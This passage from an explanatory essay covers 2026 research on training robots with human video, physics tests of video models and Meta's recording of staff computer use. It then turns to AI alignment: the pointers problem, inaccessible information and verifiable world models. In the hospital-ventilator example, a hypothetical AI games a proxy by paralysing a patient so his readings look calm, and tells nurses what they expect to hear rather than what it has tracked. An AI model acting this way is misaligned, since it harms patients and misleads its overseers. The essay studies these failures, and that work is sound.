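In 2026, several groups measured the value of human video by varying its amount while keeping the robot training fixed. In their main test, Ma and colleagues trained each model on human video, then on 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 simulated tasks. The demonstrations all took place in tidy, well-lit scenes. The researchers tested the robot in the same scenes and in scenes with random clutter, lighting and backgrounds.

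| Human video | Success in familiar scenes | Success in randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | between 87 and 89% | 21.5% |
| 50,000 hours | between 87 and 89% | 42.9% |

Human video made almost no difference in the scenes where the demonstrations took place, but a large difference elsewhere. Success in randomised scenes rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in hours of video. If that rate continued, reaching 90 per cent would take around 40 billion hours. Other changes helped far more than adding video. Ma and colleagues' best model trained on the same 50,000 hours of human video reached 68.9 per cent, and a redesigned model that also trained on robot recordings from the start reached 84.6 per cent.

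The variety of the video matters as well as its length. Yuan and colleagues found that training on a single collection of tabletop tasks gave errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as training on a similar amount of video from several sources. Data on how the hands moved also helps. In one of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, a model that only predicted future frames later succeeded in 13 per cent of trials with new backgrounds, while one that also predicted hand movements for half of the video succeeded in 35 per cent. But *Ego4WAM* (2026) reports that video without such data still improved a robot's performance.

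The improvements also appear on real robots. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success on four real tasks kept rising as the amount of human video increased to 7,831 hours. When Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot recordings, success on 20 real tasks that the robot had not specifically trained for rose from 20.0 to 30.5 per cent. *HumanScale* (2026) found that, hour for hour, human video can be more useful than robot recordings for the first stage of training, as measured by how well models then predicted a real robot's movements.

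When Yuan and colleagues increased the amount of human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours, errors in predicting the position of a real robot's wrists fell by about a fifth. Errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not fall consistently. The researchers suspect that the hand-tracking software makes errors large enough to obscure small movements, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. *EgoScale* (2026) reports steady gains on tasks for robot hands with many joints, so the limit may come from the tracking and the amount of video rather than from video itself. But video doesn't show force or touch, which matter most in the fingers.

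### Where the hands go and what the paper does

Dong and colleagues tested more directly whether a model learns from video how actions affect objects. They trained video models on up to 30,000 hours of first-person recordings from about 14,000 people. Given one frame and a record of how the person's body then moved, each model generated the next 16 frames. The researchers used software to outline the hands and the handled objects in the generated and real videos, then divided the area the two outlines shared by the total area they covered. A perfect match would score 1, but errors in the software limit scores to about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects.

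When the movements were also drawn into the video as a skeleton, the hands scored close to 0.8 and had almost stopped improving. Objects scored only 0.53 after 30,000 hours, and a curve fitted to the results levels off at 0.57. In one example, the hands were in almost exactly the right place, but the paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout. A model four times as large raised the limit for objects by 0.03. Training the model to focus on regions where objects were moving raised the score by 0.02.

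The high score for hands is not very impressive, since the model was given their movements. The score for objects is a better test of a world model because it measures how well the model predicts what an action will cause. Some of the shortfall there is unavoidable, since neither a model nor a person can tell from a single picture how heavy a box is or how stiff a sheet of paper is. Dong and colleagues did not test people, so nobody can say how much of the shortfall is due to missing information and how much to poor prediction.

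### Physics tests for models and people

*Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 1,200 simulated scenes. Viewers saw about a second and a half of video and predicted whether two particular objects would touch. About 100 people judged each scene. The best model, V-JEPA2, had learned by predicting compressed representations of hidden parts of videos. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained a small network on about 8,000 labelled scenes to read an answer from its internal activity.

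The model answered 73.2 per cent correctly and people 74.2 per cent, but they did well on different scenes.

| What happens in the scene | V-JEPA2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Objects link together | 75.6% | 63.8% |
| Objects collide | 83.8% | 80.3% |
| Dominoes fall | 58.2% | 68.7% |
| Objects roll or slide | 75.9% | 87.7% |

The model's answer differed from the majority of people on 26.4 per cent of scenes, whereas two random halves of the human group differed on only 4.8 per cent. If the model and people had made unrelated mistakes, they would have disagreed on more than a third of scenes, so some scenes are hard for both. Li and colleagues think the model relies on patterns in the visible scene, while people simulate what comes next. The result for dominoes fits this explanation, since a viewer has to follow a chain of events that has not happened yet. But their evidence is a correlation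 and doesn't show how either the model or people reach an answer.

Another test measures whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object passing through a wall. The score depends heavily on how researchers read the answer from the model. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, got 57.9 per cent from a large version of V-JEPA2 with a very simple readout, where guessing would score 50. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 41 per cent with a simple readout and 78 with one that could compare different moments in the video. A low score may therefore mean only that the readout was too simple, and a high score may partly reflect what the readout itself learned.

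Hristov and colleagues also measured the model's prediction error, which needs no readout. Researchers often use this error to infer what a model expects, much as psychologists infer what babies expect from how long they look at an event. The simulated scenes showed a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stopping at that height or falling further. Falling through the platform is impossible, and so is stopping in mid-air over the gap. The model's error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it. In the platform scenes, the impossible event therefore produced the lower error. This suggests that the error depended on the change in the ball's motion rather than on whether the event was possible.

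In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight video-generating models produce videos of 40 simple experiments, then measured the results. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it covers by the time it returns to its starting height, whatever its speed. The best model scored 57.8 out of 100. The study gives no human score for comparison, and people might also do badly if they had to draw every frame, as the students did when they drew the pendulum ball's path.

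### Recording office work

Much practical skill now consists of using a computer, which is easy to record. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would log its employees' keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements. A company spokesperson quoted in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) said that models for everyday computer tasks "need real examples of how people actually use them". An internal announcement said that models good at research and coding still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus, another small example of Moravec's pattern.

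Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that employees could not opt out at first, and that more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that the data would help to replace them. Meta then let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reports that Meta suspended the programme in June after the data turned out to be accessible across the company. Meta has not said whether any model was trained on the data.

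This is only one employer, but such logs have the same limits elsewhere. They would record that an accountant opened last year's invoice before approving a payment, but not that the amount had looked odd to her. A network could learn to open old invoices at the right moments without learning what to look for in them. Asking her would probably help, because she was attending to the invoice and could say why she opened it. Asking her how she moves the mouse would be less useful, but the log already records that.

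### What the machine has to do for itself

More recordings of the present kind give machines examples of many more kitchens, objects and lighting conditions than robots have encountered, and in the 2026 experiments this variety consistently helped robots work in unfamiliar places. Other methods could capture some of what these recordings miss. Gloves with pressure sensors could measure force, eye-trackers could record where people look, and interviewers could ask about rejected options soon after a task, while people still remember them.

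A machine also has to learn what its own body does, and human video cannot show it that. Video reduces the number of robot demonstrations needed. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video and 25 robot demonstrations per task did better in unfamiliar scenes than one trained on 500 hours and 50 demonstrations per task. But these demonstrations came from people or programs that could already do the task. They contain few of the mistakes that a particular robot will make, so the robot has to attempt the task before anyone can correct those mistakes.

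Causal confusion is another reason to let the machine act. Recordings from varied sources may happen to break a misleading connection if, for instance, some of the cars have no brake light on the dashboard. Otherwise someone has to change one thing and see what happens, which a robot can do itself by pushing an object or leaving it alone. A robot also has to act to discover things that pictures don't show. Someone who picks up a carton feels at once whether it is full and adjusts her grip. A robot without a sense of touch could watch millions of people lift cartons and still not know whether the one in front of it was full.

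In the 2026 studies of human video, robots learned mainly by imitation, so the studies don't show how much practice would add. A robot can easily practise carrying a cup of water across an empty laboratory, but practising at a party is slow and risky because a mistake could scald someone. The robot can practise in a simulator first, and Dong and colleagues note that simulators represent contact and force exactly, though they handle complicated materials badly. Simulating a party would also require simulated guests, and building them would require a good model of how people move when they aren't thinking about the robot.

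## Where an AI system needs the human model and not just a correct one

A robot can learn to carry water across an empty laboratory without anyone's intuitions about liquids, because it can find out from its own spills how fast it can turn. But if its owner asks it to take a cup of coffee to her mother "without making a fuss", practice with water will not teach it what she would call a fuss. It could measure its speed, its noise and its distance from every guest perfectly and still not know which combinations would count as one.

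People who build AI systems want a world model both to predict what will happen and to act on what people ask for and care about. Any accurate model is enough for prediction. For the second purpose, the system also has to identify what people's words refer to, so its model has to divide up the world roughly as people's own models do.

### Learning from the world directly

For prediction, copying people may be a mistake. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, describes a pattern that has recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers put what they know about a problem into a program, and the program improves. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. Sutton thinks the two general methods that matter most are search, which means trying out many possibilities, and learning.

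A chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run, and that designers should build in only methods that let a machine make its own discoveries.

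The evidence on introspection strengthens this argument. Sutton would expect a machine to outgrow even an accurate account of human thinking, and people's accounts are often inaccurate, like the students' drawings of the pendulum ball.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had said that the world is its own best model, replied to Sutton within a week that human design had not gone away. The networks that transformed image recognition apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, because their designers knew that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Sutton mentions the same design feature, but as an example of how little built-in knowledge remains. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that the lesson has kept holding but asks where it stops applying. Robotics may be near that boundary. Sutton's argument relies on computation getting cheaper, but a robot learning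 to use its hands also needs recordings and practice, which have not become cheaper nearly as fast.

Sutton's argument counts against writing human knowledge into a system by hand, as Cyc's staff did, but not against training the system on text or video, which also contain a great deal of human knowledge.

Chess and Go have another advantage that Sutton does not discuss. Search and learning both need a score, and the rules of these games determine who has won, so a computer can score millions of games without asking anyone. A system that predicts the next frame of a video doesn't need a person to score it either, because its prediction can be compared with the actual frame. But when the aim is to do what a person meant, the score depends on her model of the world.

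### Keeping a patient comfortable

Suppose a hospital installs a system to control the drugs given to patients on ventilators, who cannot speak. It receives their heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and movements, and predicts all of these very well. A doctor tells it to keep the patient comfortable, but none of its variables represents comfort.

An engineer might fill the gap from the hospital's records. Suppose nurses judged patients comfortable 95 per cent of the time when their readings were calm, so the engineer sets the system to produce calm readings. A painkiller does this for 80 per cent of patients. A drug that slows the heart, combined with one that paralyses the muscles, does it for 99 per cent. By the engineer's measure the second treatment is better, but it can leave a patient lying motionless in pain. In the notation used earlier for the car's brake light,

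P(comfortable | calm readings) = 0.95

but P(comfortable | do(calm readings)) depends on how the system makes the readings calm. A better model of the body would not fix this. The theorem that Richens and colleagues proved implies that a competent agent has an accurate model of its environment, but not that the model contains a variable for comfort.

The engineer could instead have the system aim for high comfort ratings from the nurses, but that would reward whatever makes patients look comfortable, including paralysis. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives another example. An AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if she sees mass graves in a news broadcast, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that she prefers massacres to stay out of the news.

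What the doctor wants is for the patient to be comfortable, whatever the readings show and whatever the nurses believe. Comfort is a latent variable, meaning something that people infer and do not observe directly. Wentworth points out that nearly everything people value is like this. To make the difficulty precise, he imagines a person who reasons perfectly and chooses whichever action a maximises

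E[u(X) | a]

Here X stands for all the variables in her world model, u(X) is how good she thinks a given state of those variables is, and E means the average over the states she considers possible. She can only work with this estimate, but she cares about u(X) itself. For example, if someone she knew went missing ten years ago, she hopes he is happy, although she may never find out.

An AI system meant to help a person has to find the things in the world, or in its own model, that correspond to the variables in her model that she cares about. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Some of those variables may correspond to nothing. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and a doctor in 1600 might have asked for help balancing a patient's humours, the four fluids that were supposed to govern health. A system with a perfect model of the body would find no humours to balance. If it adopted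 the doctor's model instead, it would make bad predictions and might bleed the patient.

Asking the doctor to approve every action would not solve the problem, because she would have to predict each action's effects herself. She may lack the time, her model may be wrong, or the action may involve something her model doesn't contain. Watching her choices would not be enough either, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone does not reveal what someone wants. Wentworth adds that even a perfect reasoner's choices reflect only her estimates, and reveal nothing about how much she values things she cannot affect, such as the happiness of people she will never meet.

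In 2020 Wentworth considered this the main conceptual obstacle to making AI do what people want. Language models have since made part of the problem look easier. They have learned from text how people use the word "comfortable", and would probably reject the paralysing drug if asked about it. But besides having a concept that matches ours, the system has to be trained to act on that concept and not on something that usually goes with it, such as a high rating.

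### Information that people cannot get out

Suppose the hospital's system has learned to track something like pain because this improves its predictions. A number inside it rises when a surgeon makes a cut and falls when the patient receives morphine. The nurses would like to see that number, but nobody knows where it is among the system's billions of weights and activations.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, calls such information "inaccessible" because the model has it but outsiders cannot reliably get at it. Training the system to answer "Is he in pain?" by rewarding each answer that the nurses judge correct would not reliably extract it, because the system can earn the reward in two ways. It can translate its internal number into a yes or a no, or it can predict what a nurse would conclude from what she can see. The two answers agree for most patients.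 For the paralysed patient, the internal number translates to "yes" but the nurse would conclude "no", so training would reward the wrong answer.

The second way may also be easier to learn. A system that predicts events on a ward well probably already has some model of what nurses think, whereas translation needs an extra mechanism. Checking more answers won't show nurses which method the system learned, because the two methods give different answers only where the nurses are mistaken. They would need other evidence, such as what patients report when they wake up.

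Sometimes no exact translation exists. When a patient is under a light anaesthetic, the system might track his nerve signals, stress hormones and memory formation as separate variables, which can vary independently in ways the word "pain" does not allow for. Christiano has argued that an incomplete translation may be good enough if people can still learn about the consequences that matter to them. The nurses may not follow an account of the patient's nerve signals, but they can understand that he will remember the operation, or that he would ask the surgeon to stop if he could speak.

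Evolution seems to have faced a similar difficulty. Genes cannot specify where a brain will store the idea of death, because the brain has not yet learned it and the layout of learned ideas varies between people. Yet nearly everyone fears death and cares about family. It seems more likely that genes supply simpler reactions, for example to pain or to a baby's face, and that people attach values to their ideas as they learn, though genes may have some way to locate learned ideas. If values do form during learning, engineers may not need to locate the concept of comfort before training a system to care about it. But evolution had a very large number of attempts, and nobody has worked out how to reproduce the result.

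### Whether capable learners arrive at the same concepts

Translation would be much easier if machines ended up with our concepts anyway. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has done much to develop, predicts that they mostly will. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, independent researcher Thane Ruthenis summarizes it as the claim that efficient abstractions are largely features of the world, not of the mind that uses them. Different learners should therefore converge on much the same ones.

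Infection is a good example of such an abstraction. Suppose 20 per cent of the patients on a ward have an infection. Of these, 90 per cent have a fever and 90 per cent have a fast pulse. Of the other patients, 10 per cent have each symptom, and within each group the two symptoms are unrelated. Across the whole ward, 26 per cent of patients have a fever, but among patients with a fast pulse the figure is

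(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.26 = 0.17 / 0.26 ≈ 65 per cent

So the pulse is a useful clue to fever. But once a learner knows who is infected, the pulse adds nothing, because 90 per cent of infected patients have a fever whether their pulse is fast or not. A single variable, infection, accounts for the whole connection between the symptoms, and inventing it helps any learner predict many symptoms efficiently. Wentworth's example is "tree". Someone with a completely different world model could still notice that examining one tree reveals a good deal about the next.

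Pain probably fits this description, since it connects grimaces, posture, pulse and what people say afterwards. "Comfortable" fits less well because it can also cover whether the blanket scratches, whether the patient's wife is in the room, and whether he feels embarrassed in front of the students. These have little in common except that people care about them, so a machine that only predicted readings would have no reason to group them together.

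There is some evidence of convergence. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that as vision and language models improve, their measures of which things are similar become more alike, though they were still far from matching. But several results described earlier are evidence against convergence. A network learned to predict orbits without learning gravity. A video model was as accurate as people at judging whether objects would touch, but it made mistakes on different scenes than people did. Even people mean measurably different things by common nouns such as "penguin".

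Ruthenis discusses another awkward finding. When researchers edit a language model to treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, it answers questions about the tower accordingly but doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. This suggests that the model does not keep its facts about Rome in one place, as a tidy world model would. Ruthenis thinks researchers may have failed to find the tidy model, or that one may form only in more capable systems. Both explanations are possible, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute. The finding could also be the result of a clumsy edit, and it bears more on how a model organises facts than on whether its concepts match ours.

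Where a machine's concepts differ from people's, engineers can try to bring them closer. In 2025 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for vision models, which often group pictures by superficial features such as colour or background. They adjusted one model using the odd-one-out judgements that Hebart's group had collected. They then used that model to generate the same kind of judgement for other pictures, far more than people could have judged, and trained further models to match the results.

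The retrained models matched people's judgements better on both broad distinctions, such as animals versus vehicles, and finer ones. They also got better at learning new categories from a few examples and at recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

The experiment gives some support to both sides. Good vision models had not already converged on human concepts, or there would have been little to adjust. But human groupings also improved the models at tasks other than imitating people, which suggests that the groupings reflect something useful about the world. However, the method also passes on the teacher's mistakes. For example, if nurses sorted videos of patients in the same way, they would again group the paralysed patient with the comfortable ones.

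### A world model that people could read

Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (September 2025) proposes avoiding translation by having a computer produce a world model that people can read, like a vast program with an organised structure. The model would have no goals of its own, and people would use it to solve problems such as controlling more dangerous AI.

The plan relies on compression, which could discover the concept of infection in the ward example. Suppose the hospital records ten symptoms, each as common as fever and each linked to infection in the same way. Storing them separately takes at least 8.3 bits per patient. If the file first records whether the patient is infected, which takes 0.7 bits, each symptom becomes more predictable and the total falls to 5.4 bits. A program searching for the shortest file would therefore introduce a variable for infection without being given one. Ruthenis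 would measure length in a language that people understand, such as Python, so that an unreadable network with billions of separate weights would count as very long.

Ruthenis's main evidence that a powerful world model can be readable is the human one, which appears to be "autosymbolic", meaning that the person who has it can read it as a structure of symbols. This contradicts Premise 2, that people cannot observe their world model, and critics objected. One commenter asked why, if people could read their own models, it is so hard to switch to the other hand, learn to paint what one sees, or state the grammar one uses. Ruthenis replied that people can retrieve and reason with every concept they have, such as "cat" or "tree", and that the readable part of their knowledge includes all of science. The critic answered that science passes from person to person, so it consists of whatever people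 managed to express. A scientist's own reasoning is often opaque, even to the scientist.

The experiments described earlier mostly support the critic. People can use the concept "cat" in an argument but cannot say how they recognise a cat, just as the chick sexers could not say how they recognised a male. Ruthenis concedes in a footnote that parts of a human world model may be accessible only through intuition, and would settle for a machine's model that is as readable to us as our own. Such a model would still be very valuable. But the human mind is then evidence only that the explicit part of a world model can be readable, and much of the predicting happens in the implicit part.

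Other commenters doubted that a model could be both powerful and readable. One cited a theorem by the computer scientist Shane Legg that powerful predictors have to be complex. Ruthenis answered that Wikipedia is complex too, and people can still read it one article at a time. This is a fair reply to the theorem, but people wrote Wikipedia for others to read. A program that searches for the shortest description doesn't select for readability, and some very short Python programs are baffling.

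The work is at an early stage. Ruthenis divides it into three problems. The theory is most developed for the first, learning an abstraction when somebody has already picked out the right data. It is less developed for the second, recognising the same abstraction in new data, as when a pattern drifts across a grid and occupies different squares. It has hardly begun for the third, choosing which data to group together. Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, admits that solving either of the first two problems requires a solution to the other, and compares the third to research taste, a researcher's sense of what is worth paying attention to. The critic had given research taste as an example of something scientists cannot explain, so the plan for a readable model depends on automating a kind of thinking that people apparently cannot observe in themselves.

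### Proofs about a modelled world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason for explicit world models. Tests can find dangerous behaviour in an AI system but cannot rule it out, so the paper proposes proving that a system is safe, or at least that its probability of causing harm is below some limit. This requires a world model that describes mathematically what the system's actions would cause, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification within the model.

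For the hospital, a specification might be that the patient's blood oxygen stays above 90 per cent. With a good enough model of the lungs and the ventilator, a verifier could check this for any sequence of actions the system might take. The proof would be only as good as the model. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps justifies a confidence of at least

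(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a system that acts once a minute with ε = 0.0001, this is about 87 per cent after a day and 36 per cent after a week.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained network that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that experts have fully checked rank higher, as do models proved to follow from the laws of physics. They think engineers can write some models by hand, as they already do for aircraft controllers, but that complex systems will need machine learning, perhaps with language models writing the world models as code. Writing a world model this way will raise the same difficulties as writing axioms for cracking an egg.

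"Comfortable" is harder to specify than blood oxygen. One of their proposals is to write the specification in logic but let a trained network determine which physical states count as pain, for example. The verifier could then prove that the patient will almost never be in a state the network labels as pain. If the network had learned from nurses' ratings, the proof would also hold for the paralysed patient. This approach moves the pointers problem into the specification, where it is at least easier to see.

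People are also part of the world that the model has to describe. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest using an over-approximation, which lists everything a person might do without predicting which, and proving that the system is safe in every case. A visitor to the ward might sit down, adjust the pillow or trip over a cable, but might also switch off the ventilator. If the list includes that, no system can guarantee the patient's oxygen. If the modeller leaves it out, she is relying on her unproved judgement of what visitors do.

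Critics have concentrated on this point. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach, and in the discussion of it, one critic asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another comment called the idea that useful ones are feasible "risible". Martinez Suñe answered the complaint that supporters promise a failure rate of zero by saying that they promise only a measured level of risk, which is what the 2024 paper proposes.

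Dalrymple and colleagues also anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that can carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This shows that a machine could have such a model, but not that people could read and check it. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

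The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has changed course. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It originally aimed to show that AI could run systems such as power grids with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only with such guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would concentrate on general tools for modelling and proof. Ammann explains in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building the tools, and will end in 2027.

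According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and now focuses on cybersecurity. This change reduces the need to model people, although that was not ARIA's reason for making it. The rules of a programming language determine what a program does, so a verifier can often work without a model of human behaviour.

Somebody still has to specify what the program should do. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check. The programme therefore also funds tools to help people put their goals and requirements into words, including when their knowledge is tacit. One of its teams, which models the supply of medicines, began much as the knowledge engineers of the 1970s did, by interviewing more than 80 people in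 the industry.
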